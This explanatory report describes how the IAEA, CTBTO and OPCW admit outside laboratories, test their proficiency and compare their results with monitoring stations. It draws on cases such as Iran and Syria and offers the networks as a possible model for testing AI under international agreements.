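# Treaty Laboratory Networks as Models for AI Testing Facilities

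## Why treaty secretariats use outside laboratories

Several arms control treaties depend on laboratory evidence, and much of the analysis happens in laboratories that the treaty organisations do not own. These laboratories are in member states and usually have other work to do. Each organisation's permanent staff, its secretariat, approves and tests them and sends them samples. One such network serves the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Others serve the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

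The evidence can be very small. Todd Mock, an analyst at the IAEA, says the agency can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. To take a sample in a nuclear plant, an inspector opens a sealed kit, puts on latex gloves, wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and puts the cloth in its own bag. Staff at the agency's laboratory near Vienna pack the kits in a clean room, and the inspector opens one only at the sampling spot, because a speck of uranium from elsewhere would ruin the result. The method works because every process leaves dust behind. In an IAEA article, Stephan Vogt, the head of the laboratory that prepares the kits, compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where a speck remains however much you clean.

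On 22 January 2023 inspectors took environmental samples at Fordow, an underground Iranian plant near Qom that enriches uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. The plant's centrifuges were then enriching to as much as 60%, and the samples contained particles above that level. The IAEA told Iran that the finding was inconsistent with its declaration, and Iran answered that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred, according to NDTV. Enrichment levels can spike by accident, but this spike was relatively large, according to TimesLIVE (2023), and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%. Iran's reported reply addressed the cause of the particles and did not dispute the measurement, which is roughly what a secretariat hopes for when it uses outside laboratories.

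In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its 35-country Board of Governors that Iran had not credibly explained man-made uranium particles at three other sites, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, which it had never declared (UN News, 2025). That month, partly because of these particles, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the agency inspects the country. The vote could have led to renewed UN sanctions, according to DW. In the resolution, which the IAEA (2025) released on 12 June, the governors also objected to poor co-operation and to Iran's "sanitizing locations".

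### Who could do the analysis

A finding with such consequences has to convince people who would rather not believe it, especially the accused government and its allies. If the result clears that government, the finding also has to convince its accusers.

A treaty secretariat cannot leave sample analysis to the inspected state. States report to the IAEA how much nuclear material they hold, and the agency takes samples to check the reports. If the state's own laboratory analysed those samples, the state would be confirming its own figures. The larger problem is that a government with something to hide has every reason to keep it out of its laboratory's reports too.

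Syria is a clear example of why treaty secretariats use outside laboratories. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) traces the case from September 2007, when Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Deir el-Zour province. Bashar al-Assad's government denied any undeclared nuclear activity, refused the IAEA's first request for access in 2008 and later cleared the site. In 2024, inspectors took samples from three locations linked to the reactor. Grossi told the Board that analysis of the samples from one location had found a significant number of man-made particles of natural uranium, some of them consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Today, 2025).

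Seventeen years after the bombing, and despite a flat denial, the laboratory result suggested that there had been a reactor, but those particles did not prove it. Proof came in August 2026, after Assad's fall, when excavation uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with one. The new government also showed inspectors about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at another, previously undeclared site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

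Sample volume seems to be a poor explanation for the CTBTO's use of outside laboratories. *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network*, by Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues, reports that the organisation's certified laboratories analysed 4,587 particle samples between January 2006 and July 2025. That is about 230 a year, or some 17 for each of the 14 laboratories. Four in five were routine checks on the monitoring stations, and only 176, about nine a year, were in the most suspicious category. One well-equipped laboratory could perhaps manage much of that load.

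Using outside laboratories saves treaty secretariats money. The instruments and trained staff are expensive, but national institutes keep many of them anyway for radiation protection or defence, so a secretariat that buys analyses one at a time pays only a small share of the cost. Outside laboratories also develop new methods. Several members of the IAEA's network are working on ways to determine the age of a uranium particle, which would help the agency check a government's claim that a trace was left by old, innocent activity.

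The strongest reason is probably credibility. A government that distrusts the secretariat will distrust the secretariat's own laboratory, and with only one laboratory there is no second opinion. A result is harder to dismiss when laboratories in two unrelated countries agree on it, especially if one of those countries is friendly to the government. Rozmaric and colleagues, most of them CTBTO staff, write that the purpose of certification is to give the states confidence in the laboratories' work. The argument holds only as long as the laboratories can be relied on to report against their own governments' wishes, which requires separate protections.

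These laboratories report what a sample contains, but they do not decide whether a state has broken a treaty. The secretariat considers the results alongside declarations, satellite images and inspectors' observations, and governments draw the conclusion. The test ban treaty explicitly leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the states.

Laboratories also cannot help where nobody can take a sample. Grossi told the IAEA Board in June that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). On 27 October he was still asking Iran for access to its nuclear material, this time before the UN Security Council (nuclear-news, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

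### The three networks

The IAEA's Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) handles two kinds of sample. Nuclear material samples come from a plant's declared stock, and the agency uses them to verify that stock. Environmental samples, such as the cotton swipes, can reveal material or work that a state never declared. Inspectors collect both kinds, and the agency's own laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, analyse them along with the rest of the network. The inspectors' authority comes from safeguards agreements, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons; 191 states had an agreement in force in mid-2025. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 26 qualified laboratories in the network, in 13 states and the European Commission. These states include China, Russia and the United States,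 but not Iran or Syria.

The CTBTO's seismic and other sensors can locate an explosion but cannot reliably show that it was nuclear, as radioactive debris can. The treaty therefore provides for 80 radionuclide stations, which draw air through filters and look for radioactive isotopes. Most of these isotopes emit gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a plot of the energies shows which isotopes the filter has caught and how much of each. Stations that measure particles each send one plot a day to the organisation's data centre in Vienna, where software and then human analysts sort the samples into five levels. Levels 1 and 2 cover natural isotopes. Level 3 covers man-made isotopes that are usual at that station, such as those from the 1986 Chornobyl accident that some European stations still detect. A level 5 sample may contain several isotopes typical of a nuclear explosion, and it goes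 automatically to two laboratories, whose analysis can take seven days, according to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*.

Part I.C of the Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides the legal basis for using outside laboratories (CTBTO, 2023). The secretariat certifies the laboratories and pays them a fee for each service under contract. Unusually, the treaty itself lists the laboratories, sixteen in all, each in a different country. In 2025, fourteen of them were certified to analyse particles, and five of those were also certified for noble gases. Noble gases matter because xenon can seep out of an underground test that traps the particles. Being listed evidently does not guarantee that a laboratory is ready or competent, since two of the sixteen were still uncertified almost thirty years after the negotiators wrote the list.

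OPCW laboratories look for chemical warfare agents and related compounds. The secretariat can send them samples from inspections of chemical plants, visits to storage depots and investigations of alleged chemical attacks, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The director-general designates laboratories under detailed rules that the member states adopted after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, beginning in May 1997. Any laboratory in a member state may apply, so the number changes. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a note of 23 March, lists 29 laboratories in 24 states. Four were temporarily suspended and could not receive real samples, which left 25. A separate designation covers biomedical samples. Iran, which is absent from the IAEA's network, has a laboratory on the OPCW's environmental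 list, as do Russia, China, the United States, India and Pakistan.

"Qualified" at the IAEA, "certified" at the CTBTO and "designated" at the OPCW all mean that the secretariat has approved an outside laboratory. All such laboratories can be called "network laboratories".

The CTBTO also differs from the other two because its treaty, the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, is not in force. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, but it takes effect only after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Those states were chosen because they had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the negotiations. Until then, a Provisional Technical Secretariat certifies laboratories on behalf of a preparatory commission. The laboratories already analyse samples for it, and signatory states see the results. But the treaty's duty to co-operate in monitoring does not yet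 bind any state, so the network depends on contracts and goodwill. There is also no Executive Council, which would approve on-site inspections and agree to further laboratories. If a laboratory found fresh fission products on a filter, inspectors would have no treaty right to visit the place they came from. Still, the 4,587 samples show that states can run a laboratory network for two decades before its treaty takes effect.

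### What a trustworthy result requires

A treaty laboratory's accreditation comes from a recognised body outside the treaty system. This body examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and records, and attests that it is competent to carry out a stated kind of test. It usually assesses the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The OPCW asks for accreditation that covers chemical warfare agents, so a laboratory accredited only for testing drinking water would not qualify.

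In a proficiency test, several laboratories analyse samples whose contents only the organiser and its helpers know, and the organiser grades the answers. The test shows whether a laboratory gets the right answer, while accreditation shows only that its procedures are sound. For the 58th OPCW proficiency test, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped with the evaluation (OPCW, 2026). Twenty-five states nominated 32 laboratories, including those two.

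A reference material is a substance with precisely known properties. A nuclear laboratory tests its instrument on uranium of known composition before measuring an unknown particle, much as a shopkeeper checks scales with a one-kilogram weight. Member states supply some of the IAEA's reference materials.

Chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held a sample between its collection and the final report, together with the seals that would reveal tampering. Without such a record, even a flawless measurement shows only what was in the sample that reached the laboratory, and an accused government could say that somebody had switched it. The OPCW treats custody as a separate skill and examines laboratories on it in its proficiency tests.

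### The question for AI

If states agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence, for instance by capping the computing used to train a model or by banning models with certain abilities, the evidence of compliance would be a data centre's records or a model's behaviour under test. An examination of that evidence by the suspected state alone, or by its rivals alone, would not be trusted. An international secretariat might lack the machines, the specialists or the trust to do all the work itself, so it might need outside laboratories.

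## How a laboratory is admitted

The IAEA and the CTBTO both require a laboratory to show that it can analyse samples correctly before it analyses real ones for them, but they select candidates differently. The IAEA secretariat and a government agree on a candidate, which must then qualify. Governments chose the CTBTO's sixteen laboratories while negotiating the treaty, and CTBTO staff have been certifying them since then.

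### What the IAEA approves a laboratory for

The IAEA qualifies a laboratory only for particular kinds of work. Savannah River National Laboratory, an American member of the network, lists five in *Network of Analytical Laboratories*. Two of them, nuclear material analysis and environmental sample analysis, cover most of what inspectors bring back. Another covers heavy water, which some reactors use in place of ordinary water. Material characterisation examines properties other than quantity, such as impurities, which can help show whether a state's declaration is complete. The last covers laboratories that supply reference materials and quality control.

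Laboratories analyse environmental samples in bulk or by particle. In bulk analysis a laboratory burns and dissolves the whole cotton swipe, then measures the total uranium and plutonium and their average isotopic composition. In particle analysis it picks out single grains and measures each one. One grain of highly enriched uranium among thousands of natural ones would barely change the average, so bulk analysis could miss it. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* lists nine outside laboratories that could do particle analysis in January 2022, ten that could do bulk analysis, three that could analyse nuclear material, and one, in Hungary, that could analyse heavy water. Some laboratories are counted more than once.

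### The IAEA's route

A laboratory joins the network through a government. Many member states have a support programme, through which they give the IAEA money, equipment or experts' time on top of its regular budget. There were 22 such programmes in January 2022. IAEA staff send the state's programme a proposal, for instance to qualify a certain laboratory for bulk analysis. If the programme accepts, the IAEA appoints a task officer and the state appoints a contact. The two plan the work, meet to review progress and close the task once it has met its objective.

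A government can also leave the agency's proposal unanswered. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013* reports that the agency was still waiting for South Africa to answer a proposal from 2009 and for Canada to answer one from 2010. South Africa still had no laboratory in the network in 2022. In Germany, by contrast, the economics ministry nominated Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large public research centre, in 2013, according to the centre's *Nuclear Reference Materials and Analytics*.

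The two sides then agree on what work the laboratory will do. Jülich and the IAEA decided that the centre would try to qualify as a maker of reference particles, the tiny grains of known composition that particle laboratories use to test themselves. This choice can change. Argentina began with a candidate laboratory for environmental samples, then put that task on hold and proposed a heavy water laboratory instead.

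A candidate laboratory then analyses trial samples. During the 2012–2013 programme, two Chinese laboratories were just beginning this stage, and a South Korean one was measuring its test samples. Belgium's nuclear research centre, SCK, and a French laboratory at Saclay were about to analyse a second set, so one round is evidently not always enough.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, for example, could join for bulk analysis only if it could detect and weigh 1 nanogram of uranium (a billionth of a gram) and 1 picogram of plutonium (a trillionth) in any sample. The figures come from South Korea's Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, in a Yonhap report carried by Philippines Today.

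The IAEA also recommends how accurate a laboratory's measurements should be, and the institute later measured its own work against those goals. *Validation of Bulk Analysis with Simulated Swipe Samples* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2015) lists them. A laboratory's figure for total uranium should be within 40% of the true value when the sample holds 10 nanograms, and its figure for plutonium should be within 20% at 1 picogram. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 should be within 2%. This limit is much tighter than the one for total uranium, and the ratio, which shows how enriched the uranium is, matters far more to an inspector looking for undeclared work.

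The institute's staff prepared three cotton swipes with about 10 nanograms of uranium and 3 picograms of plutonium on each. Their results for total mass were off by at most 8.8% for uranium and 11% for plutonium, well within the goals. They also measured a blank swipe from the IAEA's supply and found 3.9 nanograms of uranium, almost four times the amount the institute had to be able to detect. To check their result for the uranium they had added, the staff had to subtract the uranium in the cloth. For real samples, laboratories must report the total, including what was in the cloth.

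After the trials, IAEA specialists review the results. *Production of Uranium Oxide-based Reference Microparticles at FZJ* (Neumeier, Kegler and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jülich makes its particles. A vibrating opening breaks a uranium solution into droplets of equal size, which dry and then pass through a heater at 500°C, leaving grains of uranium oxide about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

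The European Commission's research centre at Geel, Belgium, prepared and certified the solution for a batch enriched to 90%. The IAEA and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States checked the solution, and Heidelberg University measured twenty randomly chosen grains. The IAEA's experts then discussed the figures with the producers and accepted them. A maker of reference materials needs this much checking because its errors would affect every laboratory that relied on its materials.

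The IAEA also helped its candidate. Neumeier and colleagues thank the agency for buying key parts of the apparatus, providing analytical support and helping to complete the qualification. This help makes sense here, even though the agency was also the examiner, because it badly needed the particles and outside laboratories did much of the measuring. It would be harder to defend if the candidate were a laboratory whose results might one day be used to accuse somebody.

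A laboratory qualifies only for the work it was tested on. The US Department of Energy's Savannah River laboratory joined the network in February 2016 for one method of measuring plutonium, thermal ionisation mass spectrometry. It added two more methods for nuclear material in 2022 and qualified separately to make reference particles in 2023 (Savannah River National Laboratory, 2023). The Korean institute qualified for bulk analysis in 2012 but had to join separately for particle analysis, and it was on both lists by 2022.

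A laboratory's rooms and equipment can change after it qualifies. Soon after its admission, the Korean institute opened a new clean laboratory with a different main instrument from the one that had passed. The institute therefore ran a prepared swipe through the whole process again, and the result agreed well with the certified values (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2014, *Verification of the Bulk Analysis Procedure of Safeguards Environmental Samples*). The institute ran this check itself, but the Korean commission also expected the IAEA to send test samples to the new laboratory.

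### Two to five years, or ten

Qualifying a new laboratory typically takes two to five years, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, by IAEA staff members Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024). Jülich qualified in 2020, seven years after its nomination, as the first member of the network to supply reference particles. Savannah River reports that it spent more than six years on research and development before it qualified for the same role.

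These two cases are weak evidence against the estimate, because both laboratories had to develop a product before anyone could approve it. Jülich's particles became the first commercially available reference material of their kind only in 2019. Savannah River's six years include research as well as the agency's examination, and the laboratory initially funded the project with its own research money.

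A better test is to check which of the candidate laboratories in the 2012–2013 programme appear in the January 2022 lists.

| Candidate | Work | Stage in the 2012–2013 programme | Position in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Institute of Radiation Protection and Dosimetry | Environmental samples | Passed | Qualified for bulk analysis |
| South Korea, Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute | Environmental samples | Measuring test samples | Qualified for bulk and particle analysis |
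| Australia, University of Western Australia | Particle analysis | Candidate | Qualified |
| China, two laboratories | Environmental samples | Starting | One Chinese institute qualified, for particle analysis |
| France, Saclay | Nuclear material | Second set of test samples due | A laboratory of the same French commission qualified |
| Belgium, SCK | Nuclear material | Second set of test samples due | A Belgian laboratory still under qualification |
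| Argentina | Heavy water | Under way | Still under qualification |
| Czech Republic, Řež | Bulk analysis | Candidate | Not listed |
| Hungary, Budapest | Environmental samples and nuclear material | Candidate | A Hungarian institute listed for heavy water only |

Roughly half of these candidates qualified. The Korean laboratory seems to fit the IAEA's estimate, since it was already measuring test samples when the programme was written and had qualified by the end of 2012. Belgium and Argentina do not fit it. The agency had hoped to finish both tasks by the end of 2012, but nine years later each country still had a laboratory waiting to qualify. The Czech candidate was no longer mentioned.

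The most likely explanation is that "two to five years" covers only laboratories that succeed at an established kind of analysis. A secretariat planning a network would also need to know about those that stall. Some of the stalling may reflect a lack of urgency. The IAEA analyses practically all its nuclear material samples at Seibersdorf and wants outside laboratories for this work mainly as a backup and a check on quality, so the slow Belgian qualification did it little harm.

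For environmental samples, however, the IAEA is short of capacity. In 2022 it hoped to qualify up to three new laboratories for this work within two years. The whole network, which also handles other kinds of work, grew from 24 outside laboratories in January 2022 to 25 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. The IAEA's *Top priority capabilities update for 2024 2025* still listed qualifying new laboratories among the most pressing needs.

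### The CTBTO's route

The treaty lists the CTBTO's laboratories, so governments don't have to nominate them. The Provisional Technical Secretariat must establish whether each one is fit for the job. It uses ISO/IEC 17025, an operational manual on radionuclide monitoring and the exchange of its data, and a document on certification, CTBT/PTS/INF.96.

INF.96 grew from 29 pages in its first draft, the UN's *Certification of IMS radionuclide laboratories* (1999), to 89 in its fourth revision, the CTBTO's *Certification of radionuclide laboratories* (2002). The secretariat now uses the tenth revision, whose title also covers noble gases and later visits to certified laboratories.

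A laboratory applies the ISO standard to its own work, sends its documents to Vienna and analyses test samples. Secretariat staff visit it before the secretariat decides whether to admit it. The organisation has run proficiency tests for particle samples since 2000, when none of the sixteen laboratories had yet entered service.

Certification has to cover several different jobs. Rozmaric and colleagues explain that a laboratory may have to confirm a monitoring station's routine result, or measure the sample more precisely than the station could. After a suspicious reading, it has to determine whether fission products are present. If a station's detector fails, the laboratory may have to take over its measurements temporarily.

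A laboratory certified for particles needs a separate certificate for noble gases. The member states decided only later to include radioactive noble gases in the verification network, and the laboratories then needed new equipment sensitive enough for four forms of xenon. The Austrian company Seibersdorf Labor, which is separate from the IAEA's laboratories in the same village, was the first of the sixteen to enter service, in 2001, according to Seibersdorf Laboratories' *New method of noble gas detection*. It received its noble gas certificate, the first in the world, in December 2014 (Seibersdorf Laboratories' *Low Level Radioactivity Measurements*).

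Other laboratories followed slowly. Health Canada's was only the fifth to receive a noble gas certificate, in June 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada raises the bar* (2023). The total was still five in 2025. Modest demand may be part of the reason, since the certified laboratories together analysed 149 noble gas samples between January 2019 and July 2025, about 23 a year.

Rozmaric and colleagues list all sixteen laboratories with their operators but do not say which two have no certificate, or why. The two are not Austria's or Canada's, since both of those have been certified. The remaining operators range from Finland's radiation safety authority to a monitoring service of the Russian defence ministry, with no obvious pattern to suggest which two lack certificates.

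### A fixed list and an open one

The treaty's list of laboratories was a political bargain. The sixteen host countries include Israel and all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Because the treaty names the laboratories, a government that signed it knew which foreign laboratories might handle a sample from its territory, and it has no grounds to complain later that officials in Vienna filled the network with its rivals.

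The IAEA's network has no such balance. Membership depends on which governments are willing to pay for years of preparation, and the United States has been very willing. By Savannah River's count, seven of the 26 laboratories are American, six belonging to the Department of Energy and one to the armed forces. In January 2022 the network had no laboratory from Africa or the Middle East, although the test ban treaty's list has one from each. The IAEA also decides whom to invite, which leaves it open to charges of favouritism. China and Russia have less cause to make that charge, because both have laboratories in the network.

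An open network lets the IAEA add laboratories as its needs change. The agency can ask for a particular technique, such as a type of mass spectrometer that measures single particles, and it can tell governments that it wants no more capacity for nuclear material analysis. When it lacked good reference particles, it could bring in a new type of member to make them. If a candidate does not reach the standard, or its government loses interest, the task can lapse quietly, as apparently happened with the Czech laboratory. A refusal at the CTBTO would be more awkward, because the secretariat would be rejecting a laboratory that the treaty names.

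The OPCW's network is even more open, and laboratories qualify for it through tests. But competent laboratories seem to be scarce, and open rules do not create more of them. In 2022 five organisations were both in the IAEA's network and on the CTBTO's list: the Brazilian dosimetry institute, France's atomic energy commission, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

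The drawback of the CTBTO's arrangement is that nobody can replace a laboratory that never becomes ready. South Korea has an institute that can measure a picogram of plutonium, but the country is not on the list, so it cannot take over either of the two uncertified places. The organisation also cannot add a seventeenth laboratory while it has no Executive Council.

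## How accuracy is checked year after year

A laboratory that passed its entry tests may be less accurate five years later. Analysts retire, detectors drift, and a clean room can pick up a trace of uranium that nobody notices. Secretariats therefore keep testing the laboratories they have approved. They send out announced proficiency tests and mix blind samples in with real ones, so that analysts cannot tell which samples are tests. They also compare the readings that two laboratories, or a laboratory and a monitoring station, report for the same sample. Their staff visit the laboratories to inspect equipment and records, and the CTBTO calls these visits surveillance assessments.

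The three organisations rely on these checks to different degrees, probably because their laboratories handle very different amounts of real work. The IAEA's laboratories receive hundreds of swipes every year, while a laboratory on the OPCW's list may go years without receiving a real sample.

### Tests and visits at the CTBTO

Every certified radionuclide laboratory must take part in a yearly test that the Provisional Technical Secretariat organises. The laboratory receives a sample, identifies the radioactive isotopes in it, measures how active each one is and reports the result as a concentration. According to Rozmaric and colleagues, the test also shows whether the laboratory has estimated its own uncertainty properly, used the required format and reported on time. In some tests the laboratory must also work out the zero time, which for a real sample would be the moment of the explosion.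 It can do this because fission products decay at different speeds, so their proportions change with age.

The particle tests have taken place every year except 2020. Over the last ten years, 95% of reported results were passes. If a "result" means one laboratory's performance in one test, fourteen laboratories produced roughly 120 results in that time, of which about six were failures. The pass rate covers only reported results, so a laboratory that reported nothing may not have lowered it. Noble gas testing has a shorter record. The CTBTO ran informal exercises from 2008 and made them formal in 2021.

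A laboratory that fails a test must correct the fault and may lose work in the meantime. *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme*, by Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues, lists a failed test among the reasons for not sending a laboratory samples to analyze.

The laboratories have some say in the tests. The agenda of the CTBTO's *Workshop for Radionuclide Laboratories*, a meeting for laboratory staff in Vienna in November 2025, included reviewing and planning the tests. Laboratory staff know which measurements tend to go wrong, and letting them help plan their own tests does little harm as long as the contents of each sample stay secret.

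Secretariat staff visit each laboratory every three years by default. They have made about 70 visits in 20 years, an average of five per laboratory, including extra visits for re-validation. The average interval has therefore been closer to four years, perhaps because some laboratories received their certificates well into the period. Staff usually find 10 to 20 points to correct on a visit, and the laboratory typically takes two to six months to correct them.

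Laboratories that nearly always pass the yearly test still have ten or more faults when somebody visits, because the test covers only one sample and the people who happened to analyse it. A visitor can also check whether the calibration records are complete and whether anyone could stand in for the one analyst who knows the software. The published totals do not separate missing signatures from badly calibrated detectors, so it is hard to tell how much the visits improve accuracy.

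### Comparing stations with laboratories

The CTBTO also compares its laboratories' readings with those of its monitoring stations. In the quality programme that Nizamska and colleagues describe, each of 73 certified particle stations typically sends one sample a quarter to one of the fourteen laboratories. Staff pick the sample at random from the station's latest 20, giving priority to any with man-made isotopes. The laboratory measures the sample again, and staff compare its beryllium-7 reading with the station's.

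Cosmic rays constantly produce beryllium-7 in the upper atmosphere, so nearly every filter holds enough of it to measure. Man-made isotopes are absent from most filters, so a programme that relied on them would have nothing to compare at many stations.

The staff calculate two numbers. The percent difference is the gap between the readings as a share of the laboratory's reading:

percent difference = 100 × (station − laboratory) / laboratory

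The zeta score is the same gap divided by the combined uncertainty of the two readings, where u is the uncertainty that each side states for its own measurement:

zeta = (station − laboratory) / √(u²station + u²laboratory)

Suppose a station reports 3.30 millibecquerels of beryllium-7 per cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one decay per second) and the laboratory reports 4.00, each with an uncertainty of 0.12. The station's result is 0.70 lower, so the percent difference is −17.5%. The combined uncertainty is √(0.12² + 0.12²), or about 0.17, and the zeta score is about −4.1.

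The programme follows ISO 13528, an international standard on the statistics of proficiency tests. Under it, a zeta score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. The invented station would have to find out what was wrong.

The percent difference and zeta can lead to different conclusions, which is a good reason to calculate both. If each side had stated an uncertainty of 0.35 instead, the percent difference would still be −17.5%, but zeta would be only −1.4, and the gap could be ordinary measurement error. When both sides are very precise, even a small percent difference can produce a large zeta. Readings of 3.92 and 4.00, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, differ by only 2%, but zeta is about −2.8.

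The invented figures are close to a real case. One station read 17.5% below the laboratory on a sample from November 2023 and 18.9% below it on one from March 2024, with absolute zeta scores of 4.0 and 4.4. Nobody found a technical fault in the detector. The station's operator had calibrated it in 2022, and the results returned to the acceptable range after the operator recalibrated it with help from the secretariat's experts. At another station, the detector had lost resolution, the ability to tell apart gamma rays of similar energy. At a third, the bad results coincided with seasonal sandstorms, which may have made the samples vary in thickness and density.

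Nizamska and colleagues report results for 2023–2024 and for the whole record up to July 2025. They separate routine samples from high-priority ones, most of which the data centre placed at level 5.

| Samples | Period | Number | In agreement | Questionable | Not in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2023–2024 | 483 | 86.6% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Routine | Whole record | 3,700 | 72.8% | 11.2% | 16.0% |
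| High priority | 2023–2024 | 15 | 53.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| High priority | Whole record | 176 | 56.3% | 34.1% | 9.7% |

The whole record includes 2023 and 2024, so the difference between the periods is slightly larger than it looks. Outside those two years, about 71% of the routine samples agreed. The stations have probably become more reliable, although a change in the uncertainties the two sides report would also change the zeta scores.

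These percentages mainly measure the stations. The laboratory's value is the reference, so the station is suspected when the two disagree. A laboratory that always read 15% too high would make a good station look faulty. The yearly proficiency test is the main protection against this, because the laboratory has to match a value set by someone else.

High-priority samples agree less often, but this may have little to do with anybody's competence. Station staff measure each level 5 sample whole, then split it and send the halves to two laboratories, and the radioactivity may not be evenly distributed through the material. Over the whole record, outright disagreement was rarer for these samples than for routine ones, but questionable results were three times as common. The one-third that disagreed in 2023–2024 amounts to five samples.

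The programme also tests how reliably samples are delivered by post. In the same two years the laboratories analysed 573 particle samples of all kinds, and another 46 analyses were cancelled. Some parcels got lost, some were returned by customs, and some stations had no postal service or sent the wrong sample. A few cancellations were due to faulty detectors at the laboratories. Delays also matter because beryllium-7 loses half its activity every 53 days.

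### Grades at the OPCW

The CTBTO's 95% is a single figure for all its laboratories. The OPCW publishes each laboratory's grade by name, so any government can check a laboratory's record before deciding whether to trust its results.

The OPCW suggests that new laboratories start with an easier exercise, the Chemical Analysis Competency Test, and it pairs some candidates with experienced laboratories that train the candidates' staff. To be designated, an accredited laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. Once designated, it must take a test at least once each calendar year, and its last three grades must still meet the same standard.

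A laboratory earns an A if it identifies every chemical the organisers added, and a B if it misses one. *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024) points out that a designated laboratory can therefore miss only one chemical across three tests. Bekiroğlu Ataş heads the Turkish health ministry's laboratory, which gained accreditation in 2019, earned As in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and then received its designation.

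A laboratory that identifies more than half of the chemicals gets a C, and one that identifies fewer than half gets a D. A laboratory that fails the test altogether, for instance by reporting late, gets an F.

According to *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014), a designated laboratory usually prepares three samples for each test, often soil, water and an extract from a wipe, and adds four to nine chemicals across them. It also supplies blanks, which are the same materials without the added chemicals. The samples are deliberately dirty. In the test of late 2000, the soil contained a lot of fuel oil, and the water contained polyethylene glycols, common industrial compounds that can hide the traces an analyst is looking for.

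The OPCW's own laboratory analysed that test's samples alongside the participants, for practice, and kept its senior chemist out of the work because that chemist had been present when the samples were prepared. The staff removed the fuel oil from the soil extract by passing it through silica gel. They then made each chemical they thought they had found, to see whether it behaved the same way in the instruments as the one in the sample. This is laborious, but they can't always rely on databases, which Bekiroğlu Ataş says often lack one or two of the chemicals in a test.

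Participants have 15 calendar days after the samples arrive to analyse them and send in a report. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), at least two different techniques must agree on each chemical, and the laboratory must attach the data. The laboratory does not have to report how much of the chemical is present. The strictest rule is that a laboratory fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there.

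Treating false positives severely makes sense because, in an investigation of an alleged attack, one might lead to a state being wrongly accused of using a chemical weapon. Missing a chemical is also serious, but a second laboratory with the same sample may still find it.

In the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, grades depended heavily on the supporting data. The organisers had added seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard gas, and a breakdown product of the nerve agent soman. According to the OPCW (2026), 12 of the 25 regular participants received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. A Hungarian military laboratory identified all seven chemicals correctly but received a D because it had not supplied enough data for any of them. Of the eight laboratories with a B, one missed a chemical, and the other seven reported them all but did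 not give enough evidence for one. All 25 participants reported one compound, a thiomorpholine, but nine did not support the identification well enough to score.

Participants could discuss the preliminary evaluation with the secretariat at a meeting in February 2026, and had two weeks to comment and to accept or dispute their grade. A laboratory that made an error must send the secretariat a report on the cause and on what it has done about it before it can enter the next test.

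Laboratories seem to have become more accurate since the early years. The OPCW (2000) reported that in the sixth test, none of the 20 laboratories that could be scored identified all the added chemicals with the required data, although two received an A for finding what one chemical had decayed into. Three others did not qualify for a score because they had reported false or irrelevant chemicals. The tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison with the 12 As in 2026 is only rough.

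Setting up a test for a new kind of substance takes a long time. The secretariat held seven exercises and a trial test on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024. A second trial, on the poison ricin, ended in March 2026, and the OPCW (2026) describes it as only a second step towards an official test.

### Suspension and withdrawal

The OPCW used to be stricter with laboratories that did poorly in tests. Under its *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998), a laboratory lost its designation if it received a C, a D, a failure or a second B in three tests. Only seven laboratories were designated at the time, so a few bad results could have emptied the network. In June 2000 the Executive Council adopted guidelines that let a laboratory keep its designation under temporary suspension instead. A suspended laboratory receives no real samples but may do other work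 for the organisation.

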